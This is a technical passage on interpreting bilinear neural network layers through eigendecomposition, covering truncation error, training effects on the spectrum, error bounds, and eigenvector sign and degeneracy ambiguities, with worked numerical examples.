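If no direction is available, the SVD can also find some in the bilinear tensor. Pearce and colleagues flatten B into a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs, so a layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs gives a matrix with 300 rows and 90,000 columns. The SVD then gives

B = Σ σ_i u_i ⊗ Q_i

where u_i is an output direction, Q_i is a list of 90,000 numbers that one can fold back into a 300 × 300 matrix, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of u_i by every entry of Q_i. The interaction matrix for u_i is σ_i Q_i, and its eigenvectors follow as usual. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* calls the flattening step unfolding. It also describes a more general method, the Tucker decomposition, which can find new axes for all three indices of B, whereas Pearce and colleagues do so only for the outputs.

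The first direction, u_1, is the unit vector whose interaction matrix has the largest sum of squared entries. For a symmetric matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Each later direction is the unit vector that maximizes the same sum while being perpendicular to all earlier ones.

One should symmetrize B before applying the SVD, because the antisymmetric part of a matrix adds to its size without affecting the output. For example, a neuron with w = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0) computes x₁x₂, and the squared entries of its matrix sum to 1 before symmetrization and ½ afterwards. For a neuron that computes x₃², the sum is 1 in both cases, so without symmetrization the two neurons would count equally in the SVD.

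It is possible to find the directions without building B. The sum of squares for a direction u is uᵀGu, where G = PKPᵀ and

K_ab = ½[(w_a·w_b)(v_a·v_b) + (w_a·v_b)(v_a·w_b)]

The eigenvectors of G are the directions u_i, and its eigenvalues are σ_i². For the one-layer TinyStories model, K is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with about 9 million entries, while B has over a billion.

Pearce and colleagues tried the SVD on a digit classifier. The most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second separated digits by whether the top stroke starts or ends on the left or the right. Some directions mostly concerned one digit, such as 5 or 6, and the less important ones were harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues did not find the results much more interpretable than those for the ten unembedding directions.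 They expect the SVD to become more useful, but also to require more computation, when there are many classes.

However, large weights are not necessarily important. The SVD ignores how often inputs activate an interaction matrix and what later layers do with the output. If we doubled one of a layer's outputs and halved the weights that the next layer applies to it, the network would compute the same function, but the SVD could give different directions. The SVD may also fail to single out any direction. For example, if the outputs along u₁ and u₂ in the table are the layer's only two outputs, every direction of length one has a sum of squares of 9. Pearce and colleagues' June 2024 paper gives a simpler reason to prefer a chosen u where one is available, which is that the analyst already knows what it means.

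### Rebuilding the layer from its eigenvectors

Since the interaction matrices for directions that span the output space determine B, one can put B back together from them. Write the directions u_1, …, u_m as the columns of a matrix U and compute its pseudoinverse U⁺, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that are not square. If u_n⁺ is row n of U⁺, then

B = Σ_n u_n⁺ ⊗ Q_n = Σ_n Σ_i λ_{n,i} u_n⁺ ⊗ q_{n,i} ⊗ q_{n,i}

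where q_{n,i} is the i-th eigenvector for direction u_n. The formula works because Q_n is itself a weighted sum of the slices of B, with weights from u_n. Substituting this into the formula multiplies B by UU⁺, which is the identity matrix when the directions span the output space.

The pseudoinverse prevents double counting. Suppose that a layer has two outputs with the matrices Q₁ and Q₂, and that we use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third matrix is Q₁ + Q₂, and the rows of U⁺ are (⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, ⅓). The formula then gives the first output the matrix

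⅔Q₁ − ⅓Q₂ + ⅓(Q₁ + Q₂) = Q₁

as it should. Using the directions themselves instead of the rows of U⁺ would give 2Q₁ + Q₂.

Pearce and colleagues add that u_n·u_n⁺ is 1 and that u_n·u_k⁺ is 0 for every other k. This holds only if the directions are linearly independent. In the example, the dot product of (1, 0) with (⅔, −⅓) is ⅔, not 1. The error doesn't affect the formula for B, which doesn't rely on these identities.

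If the directions do not span the output space, the formula recovers only the part of B that lies in their span. A digit classifier's ten unembedding directions can't span a 300-dimensional output space, but they recover everything in B that affects the scores.

### Eigenvectors as directions for an earlier layer

When one bilinear layer feeds directly into another, the eigenvectors of the second can serve as output directions for the first. If y is the first layer's output, the second layer's output along a direction u is Σ λ_i (q_i·y)², where q_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the second layer's interaction matrix for u. Each q_i·y is the first layer's output along q_i, so it has its own interaction matrix and eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues applied this to a two-layer digit classifier. Each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue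 in the second layer, which left only two first-layer output directions to analyze per digit.

The number of eigenvectors in the complete decomposition grows exponentially with depth. With 300 dimensions per layer, each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer before it and 27 million in the one before that. Pearce and colleagues think the complete decomposition is unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models or for realistic ones with attention. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) computed eigenvectors for only the last layer of a three-layer classifier of house numbers. They could trace these back to the image because the first two layers were almost linear.

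## Keeping only the largest eigenvalues

A layer with 512 inputs has 512 eigenvectors for every output direction, too many to study one by one. Pearce and colleagues therefore keep only the few whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude, which is called truncation. Truncation changes the output, so it is useful only if the change is small for the inputs the model receives.

### The closest matrix of a given rank

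Number the eigenvalues by magnitude, so that |λ_1| is the largest. Keeping the first k eigenvectors replaces Q with

Q_k = λ_1 q_1q_1ᵀ + … + λ_k q_kq_kᵀ

For symmetric matrices, the Eckart–Young theorem states that no matrix of rank k or less is closer to Q than Q_k. The distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, which for Q_k equals

√(λ_{k+1}² + … + λ_d²)

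The theorem also holds if the distance between two matrices is the most that their difference can stretch a vector of length one. By this measure, Q_k is |λ_{k+1}| away from Q, and no matrix A of rank k is closer. A sends a subspace of at least d − k dimensions to zero, and the first k + 1 eigenvectors of Q span k + 1 dimensions. These add up to more than d, so the two subspaces share a vector z of length one. Since A sends z to zero, Q − A stretches z as much as Q does, which is by at least |λ_{k+1}|.

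In the running example, 4x₁x₂ + x₃², the eigenvalues are 2, −2 and 1. Keeping the eigenvectors for 2 and −2 drops x₃² and leaves 4x₁x₂. Keeping only one of them is a bad idea, because their eigenvalues have equal magnitude and it takes both eigenvectors to describe the product x₁x₂. Every hidden neuron with perpendicular weight vectors contributes a pair of eigenvalues with equal magnitude and opposite signs, so it is worth checking that a cutoff does not separate two eigenvalues of similar magnitude.

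The theorem uses a distance that weights every matrix entry equally. If two inputs are never active together, the entry for that pair affects the distance but not the output. So the closest matrix may not give the closest outputs on real inputs.

### The error on Gaussian inputs

For some input distributions we can calculate the error of the function directly. Truncation changes the output by Σ λ_i z_i², where z_i = q_i·x and the sum runs over the dropped eigenvectors. Suppose that the entries of x are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, the numbers z_i are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of such a variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so the error has mean Σ λ_i and variance 2Σ λ_i². The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean:

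2Σ λ_i² + (Σ λ_i)²

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' formula for the average product of two outputs gives the same result when both matrices equal the dropped part of Q.

The first term agrees with the Eckart–Young theorem, but the second can reverse its ranking. Suppose that the eigenvalues are −1.1, 1 and 1, and that we may keep only one:

| Kept | Dropped | Mean squared error | With a constant offset |
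|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1, 1, 1 | 7.23 | 6.42 |
| −1.1 | 1, 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | −1.1, 1 | 4.43 | 4.42 |

Keeping only the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude is worse than keeping none. Both dropped terms are positive, so they never cancel, and the truncated output is too low by 2 on average. Keeping an eigenvalue of 1 instead drops one positive and one negative term, whose averages nearly cancel.

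Adding the sum of the dropped eigenvalues to the truncated output as a constant removes the second term of the formula, which makes ranking by magnitude optimal again. This correction matters for a classifier, because truncation can shift each class's score by a different amount. It has no effect on a correlation, which is unchanged by constant offsets. For these Gaussian inputs, the correlation between the truncated and full outputs is the square root of the kept eigenvalues' share of Σ λ_i². In the running example, keeping 2 and −2 gives √(8/9), or about 0.94.

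### Inputs with unequal variances

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that x is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix C. We can write x = C^½z, where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C, and z has variance 1 in every direction. The output becomes

xᵀQx = zᵀ(C^½QC^½)z

The earlier formulas now apply to the eigenvalues of C^½QC^½ instead of those of Q.

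In the running example, let x₁ and x₂ have a standard deviation of 1 and x₃ a standard deviation of 3, with no correlations. Accounting for these scales leaves the eigenvalues 2 and −2 unchanged but raises the eigenvalue for x₃² from 1 to 9. Ordinary truncation uses the original eigenvalues, so it would drop the x₃² term first, giving a mean squared error of 2 × 81 + 81 = 243. Dropping both of the other terms instead would give an error of only 16. With ordinary truncation, the correlation with the full output is 0.30, down from 0.94 when all three inputs have a standard deviation of 1.

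This correction could matter for digit images. Pixels near the border are almost always black, yet Pearce and colleagues found that classifiers trained without regularization had eigenvectors with large values there. Weighting by the covariance would give these pixels less influence. However, C has to be estimated from data, although the data doesn't need labels. The new eigenvectors are also perpendicular only in the rescaled coordinates, and generally not in the original input space.

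Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how badly the Gaussian assumption fails for their similarity measure, which assumes variance 1 in every direction. They trained small bilinear models with four inputs on nine distributions, including skewed, sparse and correlated ones, and compared the similarity computed from the weights with the similarity of the models' actual outputs. The two correlated above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions. In the ninth, where the fourth input was always −10, the correlation was 0.61, which they attribute to many weights no longer affecting the result. These models were tiny, and an average over all the weights may be less sensitive to a wrong assumption than the error from truncating one matrix.

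### Truncated classifiers

In their June 2024 paper, Pearce and colleagues truncated a one-layer digit classifier with 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping ten per digit, counting positive and negative ones together, lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors.

For the version published in 2025, Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with models of several sizes, training each size five times. Models of different sizes had similar accuracy when they kept the same small number of eigenvectors, and narrower models tended to have lower rank. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by as little as 0.01 percent, about one image in the standard test set of 10,000.

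However, accuracy is a lenient measure, because a classifier's answer changes only if truncation changes which score is highest. The scores themselves may still be quite wrong. Classifying handwritten digits is also easy enough that even linear models can do it.

House numbers in photographs are harder to classify. Dooms and colleagues report that a linear model reaches only 23 percent accuracy on them, while their three-layer bilinear classifier reached about 85 percent. They removed dimensions from the vectors passed between layers instead of truncating one interaction matrix at a time, and ranked each dimension by its effect on the weights of the whole network. They could remove about 70 percent of the dimensions without lowering accuracy, and about 90 percent with a small drop.

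Dooms and colleagues found far fewer effective dimensions when they ranked dimensions by the whole network instead of analyzing each layer separately. The layer-by-layer analysis gave about 83, 166, 101 and 229 effective dimensions at the four connections, while the whole-network analysis gave 2, 3, 13 and 6. A layer can thus have many sizable components even though the rest of the network uses few of them.

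Oozeer and colleagues found something similar in their maze-solving agent, where the interaction matrices for the agent's actions had many sizable eigenvalues and one very large positive one. Keeping a single eigenvector per action still let the agent solve nearly 100 percent of mazes. They also report that two eigenvectors per channel were enough to restore full performance in the convolutional layers, but each channel has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two removes nothing. Success in the maze is another forgiving measure, because the agent still solved mazes, though more slowly, when they disabled the last convolutional layer.

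### Truncated SAE features

Pearce and colleagues ran a more demanding test on three language models with bilinear layers. One was their six-layer TinyStories model, with 33 million parameters. The other two were trained on web text and had 12 and 16 layers, with 162 and 335 million parameters. In each model, they chose a layer about two thirds of the way through and used the encoder directions of SAE features as output directions. They then computed each feature's activation from its top eigenvectors alone and correlated the result with the true activation.

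With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75, which means the truncated output accounted for more than 56 percent of the variance in each of those features' activations. Keeping every eigenvector would give a correlation of 1.

These correlations cover only inputs for which the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues excluded other inputs to focus on large activations, and they say that correlations for inactive features are generally lower because noise dominates them. The correlations therefore don't reflect cases where the top two eigenvectors give a high value for an input that does not activate the feature. An analyst who wants to predict when a feature will be active needs to know how often that happens.

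As mentioned earlier, longer SAE training improves these approximations while hardly changing the reconstruction error. For one layer of the 335-million-parameter model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training length | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
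| Share of the model's performance recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled. In the least-trained SAEs, the features formed two groups, one that two eigenvectors approximated well and one they approximated poorly. With more training, features shifted toward the well-approximated group. How often a feature was active had little to do with how well the eigenvectors approximated it.

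The language model was the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of output directions. The correlation of 0.59 therefore depends on the SAE's output directions as well as on the layer. An optimistic interpretation is that longer training moves the SAE toward directions that the layer computes from a few input patterns. If so, having few large eigenvalues could help to identify good features, which the reconstruction error evidently can't do. But the experiment doesn't show that the later directions are more meaningful to a person or more important to the model. The correlation was still rising at the last doubling, so its eventual level is unknown.

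### How training changes the spectrum

Whether a few eigenvalues dominate depends partly on how the model was trained. Pearce and colleagues measured this with the ratio

(Σ |λ_i|)² / Σ λ_i²

which serves as an effective number of eigenvalues. If n eigenvalues have the same magnitude and the rest are zero, the ratio is n. For the running example it is 25/9, or about 2.8.

They found that weight decay lowers this number while hardly changing the eigenvectors. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and a simple case shows why this should remove small eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has a single output that adds up its hidden neurons, each with a fixed weight of 1. To add the term λ(q·x)² with λ positive, a neuron needs weight vectors w and v along q whose lengths multiply to λ. The penalty is smallest when both have a squared length of λ, so half the sum of their squared weights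 is λ. Negative eigenvalues work the same way with v reversed.

*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves that, among all pairs of matrices with the same product, the smallest value of half the summed squared weights is the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For a symmetric matrix this is Σ |λ_i|, so weight decay in the single-output layer effectively penalizes the sum of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. This pushes every nonzero eigenvalue toward zero with equal force, so the small ones reach it first. If the eigenvalues would be 3, 1 and 0.2 without the penalty, and the penalty took up to 0.5 off each, they would become 2.5, 0.5 and 0. A real layer also trains P and shares its neurons among many outputs, so the equivalence is no longer exact.

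*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty directly to each weight matrix. In Llama models with 124 to 500 million parameters, this made the weights easier to compress to low rank than standard weight decay did, at the same validation loss. The method could also be useful for bilinear layers, because if W has rank r, every interaction matrix in the layer has rank at most 2r.

The effect of adding noise to the input images is less clear. In the main text of their 2025 paper, Pearce and colleagues write that more noise produces a lower-rank spectrum. But in Appendix E, which they cite for this claim, they report the opposite: noise increases the number of important eigenvectors, and each of them concentrates on fewer pixels. The appendix is more credible because there they define a measure and vary noise and weight decay separately.

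There is also a plausible reason for noise to raise the rank. If Gaussian noise with variance s² reaches every input of the quadratic form, the variance it adds to the output is

4s²|Qx|² + 2s⁴ Σ λ_i²

A model that has to tolerate the noise benefits from a small Σ λ_i². Two eigenvalues of 1 contribute half as much to this sum as one eigenvalue of 2, so noise may lead the model to spread a computation over more eigenvectors. This calculation ignores what the layer has to compute, so it can't show whether this happens.

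Shifting the training images at random also raised the rank. With shifts of up to seven pixels, the classifier detected the same pattern in several places and used a separate eigenvector for each. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had little effect.

The success of truncation in digit classifiers therefore reflects the training recipe as well as the task. The standard settings for those models included weight decay of 0.5 or 1.0, compared with 0.1 for the language models.

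### Comparison with a random matrix

Even a random matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so an analyst needs a way to decide which eigenvalues are unusually large. One method is to compare Q with a random symmetric matrix of the same size, whose entries are independent mean-zero Gaussians with the same standard deviation s as the entries of Q. When such a matrix is large, its eigenvalues form a semicircular distribution that ends close to −2s√d and 2s√d. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries, about d²s², so the root mean square of the eigenvalues is about s√d. By this test, an eigenvalue is unusually large if its magnitude is more than about twice the root mean square of all the eigenvalues.

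Pearce and colleagues made this comparison for one SAE feature that responds to negations such as "not" in the TinyStories model. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, were outliers. A random matrix also gives a rough baseline for the correlations for SAE features. If it has 512 rows, its largest eigenvalue accounts for only about 4/512 of the sum of squares. For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the output from that eigenvector alone would have a correlation of about 0.09 with the full output, far below 0.65. The correlation could be higher on real inputs, which vary mostly in certain directions, so running random output directions through the same layer and data would give a better baseline.

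An untrained layer can also pass this test, so passing it is not evidence of learning. For example, if a single hidden neuron has 512 inputs and random weight vectors of length one, the vectors are almost perpendicular, so two eigenvalues are close to ½ and −½ and the other 510 are zero. The semicircle for a matrix with entries of this size ends at about 0.06, so both nonzero eigenvalues are extreme outliers. They result from the way a bilinear layer builds Q from neurons. A fairer comparison would compute Q in the usual way from random matrices W, V and P of the same shape as the trained ones, or from shuffled trained weights.

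Theory gives a better reason to expect outliers in trained networks. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks whose hidden neurons are all squares, trained with weight decay to imitate a fixed quadratic function from noisy examples. They predict the learned spectrum in two steps. First, add a random symmetric matrix to the target's matrix, with a noise level δ that depends on the number of examples and the noise in their labels. Then subtract a threshold, set by the weight decay, from every eigenvalue, and replace negative results with zero. (Their networks cannot have negative eigenvalues.)

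If δ is 1, the random part alone would produce a bulk of eigenvalues between −2 and 2. A target eigenvalue s appears as an outlier, at s + δ²/s, only if it is larger than δ. Eigenvalues of 3 and 1.5 appear at 3.33 and 2.17, while one of 0.8 disappears into the bulk. A threshold of 2 removes the bulk and shrinks the outliers to 1.33 and 0.17.

Defilippis and colleagues interpret the outliers as learned features, the bulk as learned noise, and the target eigenvalues hidden in the bulk as features that the network failed to recover. When the bulk causes much of the error, the best weight decay is just strong enough to remove the bulk. This supports truncation, although a real feature may be too weak to stand out given the amount of training data. With enough data, the predicted spectrum follows the target's gradual decline, so there may also be no gap at which to cut.

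The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and a single output. It also applies equations beyond the conditions under which they have been proved, although simulations closely matched the predictions. It is an open question whether the interpretation also holds for one output direction of a language model.

### Bounding the error

Averages and correlations leave open the possibility of a large error on some rare input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that analyzing weights could rule this out: one could measure the weights that an explanation leaves out and prove a limit on their effect. For a single truncated matrix, such a limit is easy to find. Let |λ|max be the largest magnitude among the dropped eigenvalues. The squares (q_i·x)² for the dropped eigenvectors add up to at most |x|², so

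|error| ≤ |λ|max · |x|²

This bound holds for every input. An input along the corresponding eigenvector reaches it, so no smaller bound can hold for all inputs of that length.

The bound can guarantee that truncation leaves an individual prediction unchanged. Suppose a truncated classifier scores one digit 3 points above every other, the dropped eigenvalues are at most 0.01 in magnitude, and |x|² is 100. Each score is then off by at most 1, and the difference between two scores by at most 2, so the full classifier must predict the same digit.

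In larger layers the bound is often too loose to be useful. Many transformers rescale the input of each layer so that its entries have a root mean square of about 1, which makes |x|² about 512 for 512 inputs. Suppose we drop 500 eigenvalues, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. The bound is 51.2, but for Gaussian inputs the root mean square error is only √10, or about 3.2. The worst case requires an input that lies entirely in the span of dropped eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the same sign, and the layer may never receive such an input.

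Errors also accumulate across layers. If the first layer's output y is off by a vector e, the output of a second layer with interaction matrix Q changes by 2yᵀQe + eᵀQe, and a worst-case bound has to allow for e pointing in the most damaging direction. Dooms and colleagues bound the relative change in the weights of their whole truncated network, but not the change in its predictions. They leave bounding the loss to future work.

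In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much such proofs can guarantee in practice. They trained 151 small attention-only transformers to find the largest of four numbers. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its true accuracy, which averaged 99.9 percent across the models. For shorter proofs, they replaced parts of the model with simpler descriptions and assumed the worst case for the remainder.

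The matrix that determines which numbers the model attends to was almost ideal for truncation, because its largest singular value was about 620 times the second largest. A proof that used this low-rank structure guaranteed an average accuracy of 67.5 percent. A version that handled the remainder with the singular value decomposition alone guaranteed only 28.4 percent. Gross and colleagues attribute such weak guarantees to unexplained errors that are small in practice but compound when a proof has to use the worst case for each one.

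## Sign, repeated eigenvalues and the choice of coordinates

Truncation leaves a handful of eigenvectors to interpret for each output direction, but the layer does not fully determine them. The sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary. When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, the layer determines only the subspace they span. All the eigenvectors also depend on the coordinates used for the input.

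### The sign of an eigenvector

If q_i is an eigenvector of length one, so is −q_i, and both have the same activation because squaring removes the sign. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* that k eigenvectors have 2ᵏ possible choices of sign. A set of ten eigenvectors therefore has 1,024 equally valid versions, and the software that computes them returns just one.

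Pearce and colleagues display the eigenvectors of their digit classifiers as images, with positive entries in blue and negative entries in red, so reversing an eigenvector's arbitrary sign swaps the colors. In June 2024 they adopted the convention of choosing the sign that makes the blue regions resemble the images with the highest activations. This makes the pictures easier to read, but it requires data, and those images need not show the digit in question. For the top positive eigenvector of the digit 1, the three images with the highest activations were all 4s.

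Only the overall sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. The signs of its entries relative to each other matter, since (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are different patterns. With an eigenvalue of 2, the second pattern has the activation (x₁ − x₂)². If each input is 0 or 1, this is the exclusive or (XOR) function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

Pearce and colleagues call the response of eigenvectors to images XOR-like for this reason. An image that overlaps strongly with either the blue or the red regions produces a large activation, but the two overlaps cancel if the image covers both. In classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the top eigenvectors use this cancellation to detect edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. The contributions from the two sides of an edge cancel when a patch is uniformly bright, but not when only one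 side is bright.

A single eigenvector can therefore respond to two different things. Pearce and colleagues found 1s with different slants in the positive and negative regions of the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1. If the images with the highest activations all slanted the same way, they would show only half of what the eigenvector detects. Listing the top images separately for positive and negative values of q_i·x avoids this problem.

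### The sign of an eigenvalue

The sign of λ_i determines whether its eigenvector can only raise or only lower the output along u, because (q_i·x)² is never negative. Rescaling q_i can't change this sign, since multiplying q_i by s requires dividing λ_i by s², which is positive. For the digit 1, the top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image. Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel the top positive eigenvector's response to 4s.

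But this meaning depends on the sign of u. The model fixes the sign of an unembedding direction, but singular value decomposition does not fix the sign of an output direction. Changing the sign of both u_i and Q_i leaves the product u_i ⊗ Q_i the same but flips the sign of every eigenvalue of Q_i. For the direction that separated 1, 4 and 7 from 5, the choice of which group counts as positive is therefore arbitrary.

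The same ambiguity arises in a network with two bilinear layers, where an eigenvector q of the second layer serves as an output direction for the first. Replacing q with −q flips the sign of every first-layer eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues took as q the second-layer eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue for the digit 6 and examined the resulting first-layer eigenvectors. Those with positive eigenvalues showed sharp lines specific to a 6, and those with negative eigenvalues showed vague shapes unlike a 6. Using −q instead would have made the first group's eigenvalues negative and the second group's positive.

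A strong response to only the shapes unlike a 6 would raise the score for 6, just as a strong response to the sharp lines would, because the second layer squares the first layer's output along q. Only the second layer's negative eigenvectors can lower the score.

### Equal eigenvalues

In the running example, 4x₁x₂ + x₃², lower the weight of the first neuron from 4 to 2. The output becomes 2x₁x₂ + x₃², and the eigenvectors found earlier are still valid:

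- q_1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with λ_1 = 1
- q_2 = (1, −1, 0)/√2, with λ_2 = −1
- q_3 = (0, 0, 1), with λ_3 = 1

But q_1 and q_3 now have the same eigenvalue, so they span a degenerate eigenspace. We can rotate them within it by any angle θ:

a = cos(θ) q_1 + sin(θ) q_3

b = −sin(θ) q_1 + cos(θ) q_3

The new vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to q_2. They are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, since Qa = cos(θ) Qq_1 + sin(θ) Qq_3 = a, and the same holds for b. A rotation preserves lengths, so (a·x)² + (b·x)² equals (q_1·x)² + (q_3·x)² for every input x.

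At 45 degrees, a is (1, 1, √2)/2 and b is (−1, −1, √2)/2. For the input (1, 1, 1), the activations of q_1 and q_3 are 2 and 1, while those of a and b are 2.91 and 0.09. Both pairs give the same output, but a reader who looked at q_1 and q_3 would conclude that the layer detects x₁ and x₂ together and x₃ separately, while one who looked at a and b would conclude that it mainly detects one pattern involving all three inputs.

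The rotation can't include the eigenvector q_2. Its eigenvalue has the same magnitude as the others but the opposite sign, so mixing it with q_1 would introduce a cross term. Ordering the spectrum by magnitude doesn't determine whether q_1 or q_2 comes first, but this tie does not make their directions ambiguous.

Lim and colleagues state that if the columns of a matrix are orthonormal eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, multiplying the matrix on the right by any orthogonal matrix gives another set of orthonormal eigenvectors with that eigenvalue. The sign ambiguity is the special case of a single eigenvector, because the only orthogonal 1 × 1 matrices are 1 and −1.

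### Products that eigenvectors can't separate

Equal eigenvalues can hide the structure that an analyst most wants to find. Consider a layer with the output

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

It appears to detect two separate combinations of inputs. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, −½ and −½, and one set of eigenvectors keeps the combinations apart, with (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 for the positive pair and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 for the negative pair. Rotating each pair by 45 degrees gives

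- (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, with eigenvalue ½
- (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, with eigenvalue −½

up to sign. Each of these vectors involves all four inputs equally.

A better algorithm for computing eigenvectors would not help, because the output itself is ambiguous:

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = ½(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) + ½(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄)

A layer with the two neurons on the left computes the same function as a layer with the two on the right, so choosing between them requires more information. The neurons' weights would identify the right pair, and so might another output direction that gives the two products different strengths. One could also prefer the eigenvectors with the most zeros, but this assumes that the layer's features involve few inputs.

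Modular addition is a natural task with many products of equal strength. The networks in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* add two numbers modulo 97, that is, they find the remainder when the sum is divided by 97. Suppose the input has 194 entries, one for each possible value of each number, with a 1 for each of the two actual values and zeros elsewhere. An ideal output for a given remainder is 1 when that remainder is correct and 0 otherwise. This output is a sum of 97 products of two entries, because each value of the first number has exactly one matching value of the second. Its interaction matrix therefore has eigenvalues ½ and −½, each repeated 97 times.

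One valid set of eigenvectors treats the 97 pairs separately, like a lookup table. Another consists of waves across the possible values. The paper notes that all Fourier frequencies have the same magnitude in the ideal solution, so the eigenvectors of this ideal output give no reason to prefer the waves to the lookup table. A trained network may use only a few frequencies, or some more strongly than others. Its eigenvalues then differ between frequencies, but the sine and cosine of a single frequency can still share an eigenvalue.

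### Nearly equal eigenvalues

Exactly repeated eigenvalues are common in some kinds of matrices. Lim and colleagues found repeated eigenvalues for 64 percent of the molecules in the ZINC dataset, which they represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. In a trained layer, an exactly repeated eigenvalue is usually zero, and its eigenvectors are arbitrary but contribute nothing to the output.

Trained weights are unlikely to have nonzero eigenvalues that are exactly equal. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has equal eigenvalues only if its diagonal entries are equal and its off-diagonal entry is zero, and both are improbable when training starts from random weights. When the nonzero eigenvalues are distinct, their eigenvectors are unique up to sign, but they may depend on tiny details of the weights. If we add 0.001(x₁ + x₂)x₃ to the output 2x₁x₂ + x₃², the output barely changes, but a and b become the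 only valid eigenvectors for the two positive eigenvalues. If we instead raise the coefficient of x₁x₂ from 2 to 2.001, the only valid ones are q_1 and q_3.

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far eigenvectors can move. In the form given by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, it compares Q with another symmetric matrix Q̂. Order the eigenvalues of each from the most positive to the most negative, not by magnitude. The angle θ between the two eigenvectors in position i then satisfies

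sin θ ≤ 2‖Q̂ − Q‖ / gap

Here ‖Q̂ − Q‖ is the most that Q̂ − Q can stretch a unit vector, and the gap is the distance from λ_i to the nearest other eigenvalue of Q. A large gap guarantees a stable eigenvector, but the guarantee weakens as the gap shrinks and eventually disappears.

To see how close the bound is to the actual rotation, take a 2 × 2 matrix with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and change both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.02. The size of this change is 0.02 in every row of the table:

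| Eigenvalues | Gap | Actual rotation of the top eigenvector | Largest rotation allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8° | 1.5° |
| 2 and 1.9 | 0.1 | 10.9° | 23.6° |
| 2 and 1.99 | 0.01 | 38.0° | No limit |

A change slightly larger than half the gap can also swap the order of two eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.9, lowering the first by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 reverses their order. The new top eigenvector is then perpendicular to the old one, although the two eigenvectors themselves haven't changed. Yu and colleagues use a similar example to show that the 2 in the bound can't be replaced by a smaller number.

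### Subspaces and projectors

When eigenvalues are close to each other but far from the rest, the subspace their eigenvectors span is stable even if the individual eigenvectors are not. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original Davis–Kahan theorem was about subspaces, which avoids the problem of repeated eigenvalues. For a subspace, the relevant gap is between the whole group and the other eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are 2, 1.9 and 0.5, and the matrix changes by 0.02. The bound allows the top eigenvector to turn by up to 23.6 degrees, but the plane spanned by the top two to tilt by only 2.3 degrees.

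A convenient way to represent a subspace is by its projector, the matrix

P = Σ q_i q_iᵀ

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors in the group. Multiplying x by P keeps the part of x that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. In the example with output 2x₁x₂ + x₃², the projector for the eigenvalue 1 has the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whether we compute it from q_1 and q_3 or from a and b. The projector of a single eigenvector is likewise the same for q_i and −q_i.

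If the eigenvalues in the group all equal λ, their total contribution to the output is λ|Px|². This total doesn't depend on which eigenvectors we choose, although each eigenvector's share of it does. If the eigenvalues are close but not equal, we can approximate the total by replacing λ with the midpoint of the largest and smallest. For eigenvalues 2 and 1.9, the approximation 1.95|Px|² is off by at most 0.05|Px|².

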